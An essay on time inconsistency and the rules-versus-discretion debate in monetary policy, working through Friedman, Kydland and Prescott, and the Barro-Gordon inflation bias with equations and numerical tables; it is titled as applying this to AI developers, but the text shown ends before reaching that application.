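# Time inconsistency and the rules-versus-discretion debate in monetary policy, with its application to AI developers

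## Central banks, expectations and the older case for rules

Economists have long argued over how much freedom a central bank should have when it sets monetary policy, a debate they call "rules versus discretion". Some want the bank to follow a formula or standing instruction set in advance, while others would rather let capable officials judge each situation. The debate is part of a more general question about when a decision-maker does better by giving up the freedom to choose later. For central banks, the modern answer is based on time inconsistency, a problem in which the plan that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. Companies that develop AI systems also announce plans, about the conditions under which they will train or release a more capable model, and they too decide again when the time comes. Whether the economists' reasoning applies to these companies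 depends on how it works for monetary policy.

### Interest rates, spending and expected inflation

A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States or the Bank of England, issues a country's currency and holds the reserves of its commercial banks. By controlling those reserves, it can steer short-term interest rates, which influence the cost of most other borrowing. In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, the University of Chicago economist Milton Friedman (1968) explained that the Federal Reserve pushes rates down by buying securities. The purchases raise the securities' prices, which lowers their yields, and add to bank reserves, which allows banks to lend more. Cheaper credit encourages investment and other spending, which raises other people's incomes. Raising rates has the opposite effect. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, quotes a British commission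 from the end of the First World War, which said that higher interest rates reduced the demand for business loans, which checked spending and so lowered prices.

How a change in spending divides between output and prices depends on what people expected. If an employer and a union setting next year's wage both expect prices to rise by 3 per cent, a 3 per cent raise only maintains the wage's purchasing power. Firms make a similar allowance when they sign supply contracts or print price lists. Wages and prices therefore already reflect expected inflation before the central bank acts.

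Now suppose that spending grows faster than anyone foresaw. In Friedman's account, the selling prices of goods rise sooner than wages do. Labour becomes cheaper for employers relative to what they sell, so they hire more of it, while employees accept the jobs because they still judge the wage against the old price level. Output and employment go up. Then employees notice what has happened to their living costs and ask for more, and the gain drains away. A simple equation, the Phillips curve with expectations, captures this:

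y = π − πe

Here π is actual inflation and πe is the inflation people expected when they set wages and prices. The symbol y stands for the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain without rising inflation, in per cent. (In estimates from real data a point of surprise inflation need not raise output by exactly one per cent; the equation assumes so to keep the arithmetic easy.)

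If people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 5, output runs 3 per cent above its sustainable level. Once they expect 5, another year of 5 per cent inflation produces no extra output, and keeping output 3 per cent above the sustainable level requires inflation of 8 per cent, then 11. Returning to 2 per cent inflation while people still expect 5 puts output 3 per cent below the sustainable level. Friedman pointed to Brazil, which cut inflation from above 75 per cent a year to about 45. Unemployment there rose sharply at first because wages kept climbing at a pace set by the earlier expectations.

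The original Phillips curve, which A. W. Phillips drew between unemployment and wage growth, left out expectations. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the subject, the conventional wisdom in the late 1950s and early 1960s was that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps denied this. *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* (Hall and Sargent, 2017) recounts that economists at first conceded only part of the point, and early versions of the corrected curve let expected inflation shift it by less than the full amount. If only half of expected inflation fed through, so that y = π − ½πe, a steady and fully expected 4 per cent inflation would keep output 2 per cent above its sustainable level for ever. The experience of the 1970s, together with new theory about how people form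 expectations, persuaded economists that expected inflation feeds through in full, which means that only surprise inflation raises output. How long the effect of a surprise lasts is less certain. Friedman guessed, as a personal judgment, that it would begin to reverse after two to five years and that complete adjustment would take a couple of decades.

### Rules, discretion and commitment

In this debate, a rule is a stated policy, fixed in advance, for how to act under observed conditions. Discretion means choosing the best action at each decision, taking others' existing expectations as given. Fischer treats the two as ends of a continuum. A central bank with full powers and a vague instruction to promote economic well-being is near the discretion end, and a bank ordered to expand its holdings of government securities every week at an annual rate of 4 per cent is near the rule end.

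A rule does not have to be a constant, although that second example may suggest otherwise and the misunderstanding is common. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, use the case of a government that wants to discourage building on floodplains. It could adopt a rule that flood victims never receive relief, or a rule that pays each victim 10 per cent of the pre-flood value of the damaged property. The second is a state-contingent rule, meaning that the action it prescribes varies with circumstances named in advance. One example in monetary policy is the Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap. The economist Bennett McCallum, whose work White discusses in *The Theory of Monetary Institutions*, pointed out that a central bank can respond actively to the economy without having any discretion, so long as it wrote the responses down beforehand. No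 rule can specify a circumstance that nobody thought of when writing it. Simple rules specify very few circumstances, and Barro (1982), in *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules*, counts the resulting loss of flexibility as a real drawback.

Writing a rule down does not ensure that anyone will follow it. That takes a commitment, which is an arrangement that prevents or penalises later departures from the announced plan. If nothing prevents it, a government that has promised not to pay flood relief will probably pay once ruined homes appear on television. People who understand this will keep building on flood plains. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, define discretion as the kind of rule that provides no guarantees about the government's future behaviour.

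Commitment comes in degrees. Britain's Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited the banknotes that the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. Fischer relates that the Bank lent freely and broke the limit in several later crises, and that Parliament typically excused it afterwards. The Act still constrained the Bank in ordinary years. In *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*, Plosser (2016), who had run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks full commitment is out of reach in any democracy because a legislature can change its own laws. But changing a law is slow and often difficult, which gives a legislated promise some of its credibility.

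### Simons and Friedman

The modern debate dates from 1936, when Henry Simons of the University of Chicago published "Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy", later reprinted in his collection *Economic Policy for a Free Society*. By "authorities" Simons meant officials to whom a legislature delegates its powers. He accepted them in some fields, such as health, but thought them quite unsuitable for money. He saw a free-enterprise economy as a game with definite rules, and argued that firms cannot plan if every venture becomes a speculation on what the monetary authority will do next.

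Simons was much less sure which rule to adopt. The one he liked best fixed the quantity of money, meaning currency plus deposits that people can spend by cheque. A legislature could enact it without delegating much, and administering it took little or no judgment. Yet he declined to recommend it under the conditions of the time. The same stock of money supports more or less spending depending on its velocity, the rate at which it changes hands, and velocity can swing sharply when people start or stop hoarding. A cap on money might also only drive people into close substitutes such as savings accounts. So he fell back on a rule to stabilise a price index, with the Treasury as the main agency and taxing, spending and borrowing as its tools. He disliked that this rule set a goal and left officials to find the means, but he still called it "infinitely better than no system at all". He also recognised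 the role of expectations, which later economists would make central. If the authority plainly had the power to enforce the rule, businesses and speculators would expect it to hold and act accordingly, so the rule would to some extent enforce itself.

Economists who cite Simons as the founder of the case for rules tend to leave out his caveats. He accepted "pure management" of money for the time being, and *Control of Finance as a Prerequisite for Successful Monetary Policy* stresses how much his scheme depended on first curbing short-term borrowing and banks' creation of money through lending.

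Friedman kept the aim of removing uncertainty about policy but changed the rule. According to Dellas and Tavlas in *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*, he presented his version to a congressional committee in 1958. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) proposed a law instructing the Federal Reserve to make the money stock grow at a fixed annual rate between 3 and 5 per cent, month by month and, as far as possible, day by day. White explains the figure by noting that money growth plus velocity growth equals inflation plus output growth. Looking back from 1960, Friedman saw velocity falling by about 1 per cent a year and output rising by about 3 per cent, so zero inflation required money growth of 4 per cent. He rejected a price-level rule because the link between the central bank's actions and prices was too loose and too slow for such a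 rule to guide officials' daily decisions.

Friedman's case for a rule was practical and started from how little economists know. In *A Program for Monetary Stability*, Friedman (1965) remarked that nearly every economist favoured a monetary policy that counters booms and slumps, but that one economist's version of it was anathema to the next. "I do not believe anybody here, including myself, knows enough to do any better," he said. Monetary policy also takes perhaps six to fifteen months to affect the economy, so officials who set it by today's conditions will keep tightening or easing too much. Friedman thought the Federal Reserve was right to tighten in early 1966, but that it acted at least a year late and then tightened far too much. In his view, it overshot again when it reversed course at the end of the year.

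The older case for rules also reflected a distrust of leaving monetary policy to a few officials. Between 1929 and 1933 the American money stock fell by a third while banks failed in waves. The head of the New York Federal Reserve Bank pleaded for large securities purchases to supply banks with cash, but a committee of twelve bank presidents kept voting him down. The Federal Reserve finally bought on a large scale in the spring of 1932, under pressure from Congress, and stopped two weeks after Congress adjourned. Friedman blamed a system that let a few people make mistakes of that size, rather than stupidity or bad faith, and allowed that the ablest and most public-spirited people might have made the same mistakes.

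The growth rule soon drew objections. Walter Heller, who had been President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, debated Friedman in the late 1960s, and Hetzel, in *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics*, quotes his reply: "let's not lock the steering gear into place" on a road known to have twists and turns. Changes in velocity were the most awkward problem for the rule. McCallum later calculated that velocity rose by 2.5 per cent a year between 1954 and 1986, whereas Friedman's figure was a fall of 1 per cent. With money growing at 4 per cent and output at 3, inflation would have averaged 3.5 per cent instead of zero. White partly defends the rule, arguing that velocity rose mainly because inflation did, and that inflation rose because the Federal Reserve let money grow much faster than 4 per cent, so velocity would have risen less under the rule. That seems fair, but the rule still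 has no way to correct for changes in velocity that have other causes, such as a new technology for making payments.

The argument from lags is also weaker than it looks because, as Fischer points out, a central bank that knew the lags could allow for them, however long they were. Only uncertainty about the lags counts against active policy, and it usually justifies a gentler response rather than none. Fischer is also unpersuaded that a money rule gives people certainty, since they want to know about prices and jobs and don't care about the money stock for its own sake.

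### Why discretion seemed never worse

A more basic difficulty faced every rule, whatever its content. A central bank with discretion can do anything the rule would require, and has other options as well. Let A be the set of actions open to the bank, r the action that the rule prescribes, and W(a) a measure of how well the economy does under action a. Since r belongs to A, the best action in A must do at least as well as r:

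max W(a) ≥ W(r)

If steady money growth were the best policy, a sensible central bank would adopt it without a rule, and could drop it as soon as a change in banking made it harmful. This reply also answers the arguments from ignorance and lags, because a bank aware of both could choose to be cautious. It does not answer the argument from distrust of officials, but that argument assumes officials will choose badly, so it gives no reason to bind people who are competent and mean well.

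Friedman knew the objection, called it the "stereotyped answer" to any proposal for a rule, and replied with a comparison to free speech. A majority would vote to silence most unpopular speakers if asked about each one separately, but the same people would very likely permit all speech if they had to permit or forbid it as a whole, partly because a general policy has cumulative benefits that no single case reveals. Friedman argued that a monetary rule likewise has good effects on people's expectations, which a central bank could not get by choosing the same policy afresh each time. He did not explain why, and Fischer found the basis for a similar claim Friedman made in 1972 unclear. In Fischer's judgment, discretion appeared to dominate rules until 1977. The inequality holds, however, only if W depends on the bank's action alone. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott attacked this premise that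 year by letting people's expectations depend on whether the bank is free to choose.

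## What time inconsistency is

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, asked what happens when people base today's decisions on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. They assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that the policymaker knows the size and timing of each action's effects, which Friedman thought real policymakers did not know. Discretion still gave a worse result than a rule because of time inconsistency, which can arise even when the decision-maker and the aims stay the same.

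### Flood plains and patents

Kydland and Prescott's first example resembles the flood relief case, but here the government chooses whether to build levees on a floodplain where, all things considered, nobody should live. They give no figures, so suppose that living there is worth 30 more to the residents than living elsewhere, that floods would do 80 in damage, and that levees costing taxpayers 50 would prevent all of it. If the plain stays empty, society neither gains nor loses. With houses and levees it loses 20 (30 − 50), and with houses but no levees it loses 50 (30 − 80).

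The government therefore announces that it will never build levees. If people believe this, they stay away, since moving in would leave them 50 worse off. But once houses are standing, levees that cost 50 would prevent damage of 80, so a government that cares about its citizens would build them. Residents would pay almost none of that cost and come out 30 ahead. People can foresee this, and moving in is worthwhile if they put the chance of levees above 62.5 per cent. They therefore build houses, the government builds levees, and society ends up 20 worse off, although nobody has made a mistake.

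The UC Davis lecture slides *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* give a family example of the same pattern. A parent wants a son to get a job but will pay for his education whether he does or not, and the son, knowing this, doesn't get one.

In the flood plain example, the government's plan was a threat to withhold help, but with patents it is a promise of reward. Suppose that research costs a firm 10. If the firm receives a patent on the resulting invention, it earns 15 and consumers gain 20, for a total of 35. If anyone may copy the invention, competition drives the firm's earnings to zero, but consumers gain 45 because the price falls and more people buy. Before the research, the best plan is to promise a patent, for a net gain of 25 (35 − 10). Afterwards, the 10 is already spent, and cancelling the patent raises the total from 35 to 45. But a firm that expects the cancellation does no research,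 so nobody gains anything.

Kydland and Prescott remarked that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents on this ground. Economists ask instead how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against what monopoly costs consumers. Yet the standard advice on managing total spending in the economy was to do whatever was best in the current situation, which Kydland and Prescott thought as absurd as abolishing patents. They suspected that similar reasoning was hurting the oil industry in the 1970s. People who wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits were right that the tax could not affect past investment, but companies that expected such taxes would invest less in new sources of oil.

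### The argument in symbols

Let p1 and p2 be the policies in periods 1 and 2, and x1 and x2 people's decisions in those periods. Welfare now depends on all four:

W(x1, x2, p1, p2)

and people decide according to

x1 = X1(p1, p2)

x2 = X2(x1, p1, p2)

The important term is the p2 in X1, because people in period 1 act on the policy they expect in period 2. In the flood plain example, x1 is the number of houses and p2 is whether the government builds levees.

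Suppose first that the policymaker makes a binding choice of p2 at the outset. A small change in p2 affects welfare directly, and also through what people do in period 2. In addition, it changes what they do in period 1, because they expect it. At the best plan these effects sum to zero:

∂W/∂p2 + (∂W/∂x2)(∂X2/∂p2) + (∂X1/∂p2)[∂W/∂x1 + (∂W/∂x2)(∂X2/∂x1)] = 0

(An expression such as ∂W/∂p2 is the change in W per small change in p2, with the other quantities held fixed.) A policymaker who waits until period 2 to choose finds that x1 has already happened. The long last term drops out of the calculation, which leaves

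∂W/∂p2 + (∂W/∂x2)(∂X2/∂p2) = 0

The two equations generally have different solutions. They agree only if expected policy did not affect what people did in period 1, so that ∂X1/∂p2 is zero, or if what people did then does not affect welfare, so that the bracket is zero.

Kydland and Prescott call the solution of the second equation the "consistent" policy because it is the one the policymaker will carry out. The name is a little confusing, since the consistent policy is the worse of the two. They find it hard to fault a policymaker who follows it, since that policymaker weighs every future effect of each decision. But by the time the policymaker chooses p2, its effect on period 1 is in the past, so the policymaker has no incentive to count it.

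This is why planning an economy differs from steering a machine. Many economists of the time wanted to set policy with optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for guiding systems that change over time. It works if the system responds only to present and past actions, as a furnace does. The furnace's heat tonight does not depend on its owner's plans for tomorrow. But a firm that expects a larger tax credit for investment next year may well put off investing this year. Kydland and Prescott describe controlling a system like the furnace as a game against nature, and economic planning as a game against rational agents. The agents don't need perfect forecasts, only some idea of how policy responds to events, for example that governments tend to cut taxes in recessions.

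Kydland and Prescott simulated an industry whose firms receive an investment tax credit. In each round, economists estimate how firms invest, and the government uses control theory to find the best credit, assuming that firms will keep behaving the same way. The firms then adapt to the new policy, which makes the estimates out of date and starts another round. The process usually settled on a policy, but Kydland and Prescott could find another simple rule that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one run, the economy did better for two rounds, deteriorated after the third, and ended up decidedly worse than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round. Kydland and Prescott chose the government's goals and some features of the industry themselves, so the runs are evidence that such failures can happen, but little evidence of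 how common they are.

### Taxing capital that already exists

A tax on capital discourages saving, but it cannot discourage saving that people have already done. Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, built a simple model of the temptation this creates for a government, and Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, works through a version of it. Each household starts with goods that it can consume at once or store at a profit, and later it also works. The government must raise a fixed sum from taxes on stored goods and on wages, and wants only to make the households as well off as possible. Since a tax on wages discourages work, the government wants to keep that tax low.

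Suppose that each household starts with 100 units, that stored goods grow by 25 per cent, and that the government needs 150 units per household. If the government has to fix its taxes on stored goods and wages before households decide, the best rate on stored goods is 20 per cent. A household that stores 100 units then has 125, pays 25 in tax and keeps 100, the same amount it would have had by consuming the goods at the start. It is no worse off storing them, and Chari assumes that it does. At any higher rate, households would store nothing. The government must raise the other 125 units from the wage tax.

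If the government instead chooses the taxes after households have stored their goods, it will take all 125 units, because doing so can no longer discourage storage, and raise only the remaining 25 from wages. Households that expect this consume their 100 units at the start. The government must then raise all 150 units from wages. The households lose the 25 units that storage would have added, and the heavier wage tax discourages them from working.

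| Situation | Goods stored | Revenue from stored goods | Revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bound in advance | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Government free, households foresee its choice | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Government free, households deceived | 100 | 125 | 25 |

Calvo (1978), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, found a similar problem in money. People hold less currency if they expect inflation to erode its value. Once they hold it, though, a government can pay its bills by printing more, which acts as a tax on the currency they hold. Calvo showed that if every available tax distorts people's choices and people have perfect foresight, the best monetary policy is necessarily time-inconsistent. Here the government is tempted to raise revenue, whereas the better-known temptation in monetary policy is to raise employment with surprise inflation.

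### Four conditions

The examples have four conditions in common:

1. Other people act on what they expect of a later decision.
2. They cannot undo those acts by the time of the decision.
3. Once they have acted, the decider's best choice is no longer the one in the plan.
4. They foresee that it will change.

The list assumes that no commitment prevents the decider from abandoning the plan later. Conditions 1 to 3 give the decider a reason to abandon it. Condition 4 produces the loss, because people who expect the change protect themselves against it in advance.

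Without condition 1, the plan influences nobody, so the decider loses nothing by waiting, as with the furnace. An enforced ban on building in the flood plain removes condition 1, because the number of houses no longer depends on whether people expect levees.

If condition 2 fails, people can still respond to the decision itself, so the decider has to allow for their response. If households could take their goods out of storage on hearing the tax rate, the government would go back to 20 per cent. But capital, as Chari puts it, "cannot readily be reconverted into consumption". A delay between choosing a policy and applying it also helps. If this year's decision sets next year's tax, households know the rate before they store anything, and in Chari's model the outcome is as good as under full commitment. The outcome would be worse if capital lasted from one year to the next, because some of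 it would already exist when the government chose the rate. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

Condition 3 fails in the flood plain if levees cost 100 instead of 50. The government then has no reason to build them even with the houses in place, so people believe its announcement even without a commitment. *Time Consistency*, a primer from Money and Banking, recommends a similar remedy for banks whose collapse would wreck the economy. It recommends making a collapse less disastrous, in part by requiring banks to hold more capital against losses, rather than passing a law against rescuing them. Such a law is not credible, because legislators would repeal it in a crisis.

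Governments can do something similar with their own debts. Surprise inflation reduces the real value of what a government owes, which tempts it to inflate. Persson, Persson and Svensson (2006), in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, show that each government can choose the mix of ordinary and inflation-protected debt it leaves its successor, and the dates when that debt falls due, so that the benefit of a little surprise inflation exactly equals its cost. Kehoe and Neumeyer (2003), in *The Time Consistency of Monetary and Fiscal Policies*, identify a class of models, often used in applied work, in which the temptation is absent from the start and the best policies are time-consistent. So the presence of a promise is not enough to establish that condition 3 holds, and each case needs its own argument.

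If condition 4 fails, the decider successfully deceives people. The decider still abandons the plan, but only after getting the behaviour it was meant to bring about. The deception can leave people better or worse off. In the tax model they are better off than under either alternative, because they have stored their goods and the tax on their wages is low. A firm that did its research in the hope of a patent has lost 10. Such deception is hard to repeat on people who remember it.

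### How a benevolent government can harm people who share its aims

In the tax model, the households are identical and the government wants what each of them wants, yet its freedom to choose leaves them worse off. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that this result does not come from conflicting objectives between the government and its citizens. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thinks this harmony of objectives is somewhat illusory. She points out that the households' payoffs are symmetric but not identical, and that the private sector is not a "team".

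Suppose there are a million households, and one of them stores its 100 units even though it expects the government to take everything. It gives up 100 units of consumption, and the government collects 125 units from it and can lower every household's wage tax by 0.000125 units. A household acting alone won't do this, because nearly all the benefit goes to others. But if every household stored its goods, each would give up 100 units and pay 125 less in wage tax. Households acting as a team would therefore store their goods, and would have no need to bind the government.

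The problem therefore requires what economists call an external effect, a benefit or cost of someone's choice that falls on other people. In the flood plain, the residents' choice to build costs taxpayers 50. Stokey adds that everyone would be better off if everyone could be fooled, but rational people will not let themselves be fooled. *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies* (Tesfatsion, 1986) takes a more general approach and reaches a compatible result, that the inconsistency disappears if consumers take into account every constraint on the government that their choices affect.

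Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, object that the plan economists call optimal is optimal only when judged from the first day, and quote the economist Lars Svensson: "What is special about date zero?" Once the goods are in storage, a government that keeps its promise of a 20 per cent tax does less for its citizens from then on than one that breaks it. The objection is fair, but it is about which commitment to choose and isn't an argument for discretion. Brendon and Ellison note that discretion is commonly thought to give lower welfare in every period than some feasible commitment would.

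### Similar problems with different causes

Several other reasons for abandoning a plan are easy to confuse with time inconsistency, and the most common is new information. A city might promise to keep a bridge open all winter, then close it in January because inspectors have found a crack. The city would have wanted to close a cracked bridge from the beginning, and could have written that exception into the promise. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty in this way, by letting the plan be a state-contingent rule, and time inconsistency remains. It also arises in their tax model, where nothing unexpected happens. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the decider, on the day of the announcement, would have approved of the later departure in those circumstances. The city would have approved of closing a cracked bridge, but the government in the flood plain example would not have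 approved of building levees later, because people build houses there when they expect levees.

Impatience can also upset a person's plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes people who decide that they ought to save more and plan to start next month. Suppose saving requires a sacrifice of 10 that month and brings a benefit of 15 later, and the person counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Today, saving next month looks worthwhile, because the benefit counts as 7.5 and the sacrifice as 5. When the month arrives, the sacrifice counts as the full 10 while the benefit still counts as 7.5, so the person puts off saving again. Strotz proved that such a person will reliably stick to plans only if they discount all future dates at a constant rate.

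The saver's own preferences between two dates change as the first date approaches, and other people's expectations play no part. The government in the tax model, by contrast, has the same preferences throughout. The remedies for the two problems still overlap. Strotz opens with Odysseus asking his crew to bind him, and mentions choosing to receive an academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this loses some interest. Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often, and answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

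A conflict of aims is also different from time inconsistency. A mayor who announces and then builds a stadium that residents don't want has harmed them while keeping to the plan. Electing someone with better aims would solve that problem, but it would not keep houses off the flood plain, because a caring government would build levees to protect them. Kydland and Prescott say that their case against discretion does not assume policymakers are "stupid or evil". The two problems can occur together, however. Kydland and Prescott imagine that a majority of workers could seize the wealth of capitalists. The workers might rationally adopt a constitution that forbids this, because capitalists who feel safe save more, and the extra capital raises wages.

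In some collective-action problems, a party that shows restraint is worse off because rivals take advantage of it. Two hostile states may both prefer a world with few missiles to one with many, yet each builds more because it would be weaker if it alone held back. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* mentions arms control in discussing whether states can cooperate with no government above them. A state that bound only itself would not solve this problem, and might be worse off, since its rival could continue to arm, whereas a government that could bind itself would solve the flood-plain problem alone.

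Mistaking one problem for the other can therefore lead to the wrong remedy. *Policy Cooperation Among Benevolent Governments May be Undesirable* (Kehoe, 1987) gives an example in which cooperation between well-meaning governments does harm, and relates it to time inconsistency. Governments that compete for investment, for instance, may be afraid to tax capital heavily. An agreement to stop competing would remove that fear, but the governments would still be tempted to impose the tax.

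## The inflation bias

Kydland and Prescott also applied their argument to monetary policy, and Barro and Gordon turned that example into the standard model of the inflation bias. The inflation bias is the extra average inflation that discretion produces with no gain in output or employment. As with the tax on stored goods, the policymaker chooses after people have acted. People set wages and prices, and the central bank then chooses inflation. Real central banks control inflation only loosely, but adding this to the model doesn't change average inflation.

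### Deriving the bias

Suppose that the central bank dislikes inflation and also dislikes output that differs from the level it wants. A loss function combines the two into one number, which the bank tries to make as small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

As before, π is inflation and y is the output gap, both in per cent. The weight λ measures how much the bank cares about output relative to inflation, and k is how far above the sustainable level it wants output to be. Because of the squares, one large miss counts for more than several small ones. The halves only simplify the algebra. The best inflation rate here is zero, but the argument would be the same with a 2 per cent target if π stood for inflation above the target.

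A benevolent bank could want extra output because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work. Someone who values their free time at 80 will refuse a job that pays 100 before tax and 70 after tax, although society would gain 20 if they accepted. Sustainable output is therefore lower than it should be, and k is positive. Stokey explained that the problem requires an external effect like this one.

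Output depends on surprise inflation, y = π − πe, so the loss is

L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πe − k)²

By the time the bank acts, people have fixed wages and prices and πe is a given number. The bank finds its best inflation rate by setting the derivative with respect to π to zero:

π + λ(π − πe − k) = 0

The first term is the cost of a little more inflation. The second is its effect through output, and it is negative, a benefit, as long as output is below the level the bank wants. Solving for π gives

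π = λ(πe + k) / (1 + λ)

People know what the bank wants and can solve the same problem, so they expect the inflation rate that it will choose. Putting πe = π into the bank's condition leaves π − λk = 0, and therefore

π = λk and y = 0

Inflation is λk, and output is no higher than it would be with zero inflation. If the bank could commit to a rate of inflation, people would expect that rate, and output would be at its sustainable level whatever the rate was. The loss would be ½π² + ½λk², so the bank would choose zero inflation.

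Let λ = 0.5 and k = 4, so the bank wants output 4 per cent above the sustainable level. Its best inflation rate is then (πe + 4)/3.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank promises zero and keeps the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bank promises zero, people believe it, and it breaks the promise | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Bank has discretion and people foresee its choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
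| People expect 2 per cent and the bank delivers zero | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

People do not believe the bank's promise of zero inflation because, if they did, the bank could reduce its loss from 4 to 2.67 by breaking it. If an employer and a union expected zero inflation, the bank would choose 1.33 per cent. If they expected 1.33, it would choose 1.78, and if they expected 1.78, it would choose 1.93. The process stops only at 2 per cent. The bank could still surprise people at that rate, but it has no reason to, because slightly more inflation would add as much to its loss as the extra output would remove.

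Good intentions don't solve the problem once people expect 2 per cent inflation. If the bank delivers zero inflation anyway, it causes a recession and its loss rises from 6 to 9, as the last row of the table shows. Barro and Gordon compared advising such a bank to keep prices stable with "advising firms to produce more output with given inputs".

In the model, inflation rises with anything that makes surprise inflation more attractive to the central bank. Barro and Gordon mention a higher natural unemployment rate (the rate that prevails when inflation is no surprise), higher taxes on work, and a bigger effect of surprises on employment. Inflation also rises if the bank thinks inflation does little harm, as Barro and Gordon thought many economists had argued. Surprise inflation can be tempting even if it creates no jobs, because it reduces the real value of government debt. The model therefore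 predicts more inflation in wartime, when governments need revenue most.

The result does not depend on squaring the cost of unemployment. Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment*, a textbook appendix, assumes that this cost rises in a straight line, and the bank's best inflation rate is still above zero, whatever people expect. The result also doesn't require people to be especially far-sighted. Suppose they expect last year's inflation, starting from zero, and the bank makes its best choice for each year separately. Inflation is 1.33 per cent in the first year, 1.78 in the second and 1.93 in the third, and it approaches 2 per cent. Output is above the sustainable level while inflation rises, but the gain shrinks to zero. Chappell and McGregor (2003), in *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?*, point out that William Nordhaus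 had published a similar analysis in 1975, in which people learn from past inflation in this way.

### Do central bankers want the extra output?

If k is zero, so is λk, and the bias disappears. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, thought this was the realistic case. He argued that officials who understand that they cannot hold unemployment below its natural rate will not try to, and he said he never saw anyone tempted to do so while he was at the Fed. Mervyn King of the Bank of England also assumed that central bankers do not want to push unemployment below the natural rate. Blinder's testimony deserves weight, but inflation was low when he served, so there was little bias to explain.

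Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that critics of the theory were looking for the wrong evidence. In the model's equilibrium, officials dislike the inflation they have but tolerate it because reducing it would cause a recession. They are not planning to surprise the public. This is a good answer to anyone who has searched the records for planned surprises and found none, but it works less well against Blinder, who denied that central bankers aim for extra output. Without that aim, if people expect 2 per cent inflation, the bank's best choice is 0.67 per cent. If people then expect 0.67 per cent, the bank will choose 0.22 per cent, and inflation will keep falling towards zero.

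A better reply is that officials may fear recessions more than they welcome booms. Chappell and McGregor cite Alex Cukierman, who showed that this asymmetry produces an inflation bias even if the bank aims only for sustainable output, provided that it is unsure what state the economy will be in. Suppose that k is zero, that the bank minds only shortfalls in output, and that it must choose inflation before a shock that is equally likely to raise output by 2 per cent or lower it by 2 per cent. The benefit to the bank of a point of surprise inflation is zero if output rises and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if output falls, which averages 0.5. The bank therefore raises inflation until the harm from another point is also 0.5, which happens when inflation is 0.5 per cent. People foresee this and expect 0.5 per cent, so average output is no higher.

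### Can a bank simply decline?

Unlike Blinder, McCallum agreed that central banks would like unemployment below the natural rate, but he suggested that thoughtful central bankers see that pursuing this would be counterproductive. They can therefore choose not to exploit people's expectations, even without a law or contract to stop them. Economists often shorten this argument to "just do it". In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he added that average inflation has no necessary connection with how strongly a bank responds to booms and slumps, so a bank can avoid the bias without giving up flexibility. For example, it might let inflation rise by half a point in every slump and fall by half a point in every boom, and still average zero.

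The usual argument is that a central bank with discretion cannot make people expect zero inflation just by announcing it, because they know the bank would gain by breaking its word. This seems to me decisive if only one period counts. A bank with the losses in the table prefers a loss of 2.67 to one of 4, so a bank that keeps its word must have other aims or be thinking about later years.

McCallum's position is stronger than the one-period model suggests, because real central banks have to consider later years. Suppose that people expect 2 per cent inflation, that the bank delivers zero every year, and that people halve their expectation each year as they see this. The bank's loss is 9 in the first year, then 6.25, 5.06, 4.52 and 4.25, compared with 6 every year if it had left inflation at 2 per cent. Its total loss is slightly higher after four years but lower after five. A patient bank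 might accept that. Officials who expect to be judged within two years probably would not, and once people expect zero inflation, the bank is again tempted to surprise them. The one-period model leaves out reputation, so it cannot show whether the fear of losing people's trust would then restrain the bank.

### A bias without the wish for extra output

In a 1999 survey, Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler set out a different cost of discretion, which arises even if k is zero and the bank treats booms and slumps alike. Michael Woodford developed the same idea. It relies on a newer version of the Phillips curve, in which firms change their prices only now and then. A firm that sets a price today has to think about costs and competitors' prices next year, so today's inflation depends on the inflation that people expect in future:

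π₁ = πe₂ + y₁ + u

The subscripts stand for years, and u is a shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, that raises inflation at any given level of output. After such a shock, the bank can accept the inflation or reduce it by causing a recession. A promise of tight policy next year improves this trade-off, because firms that expect lower inflation next year raise their prices less now.

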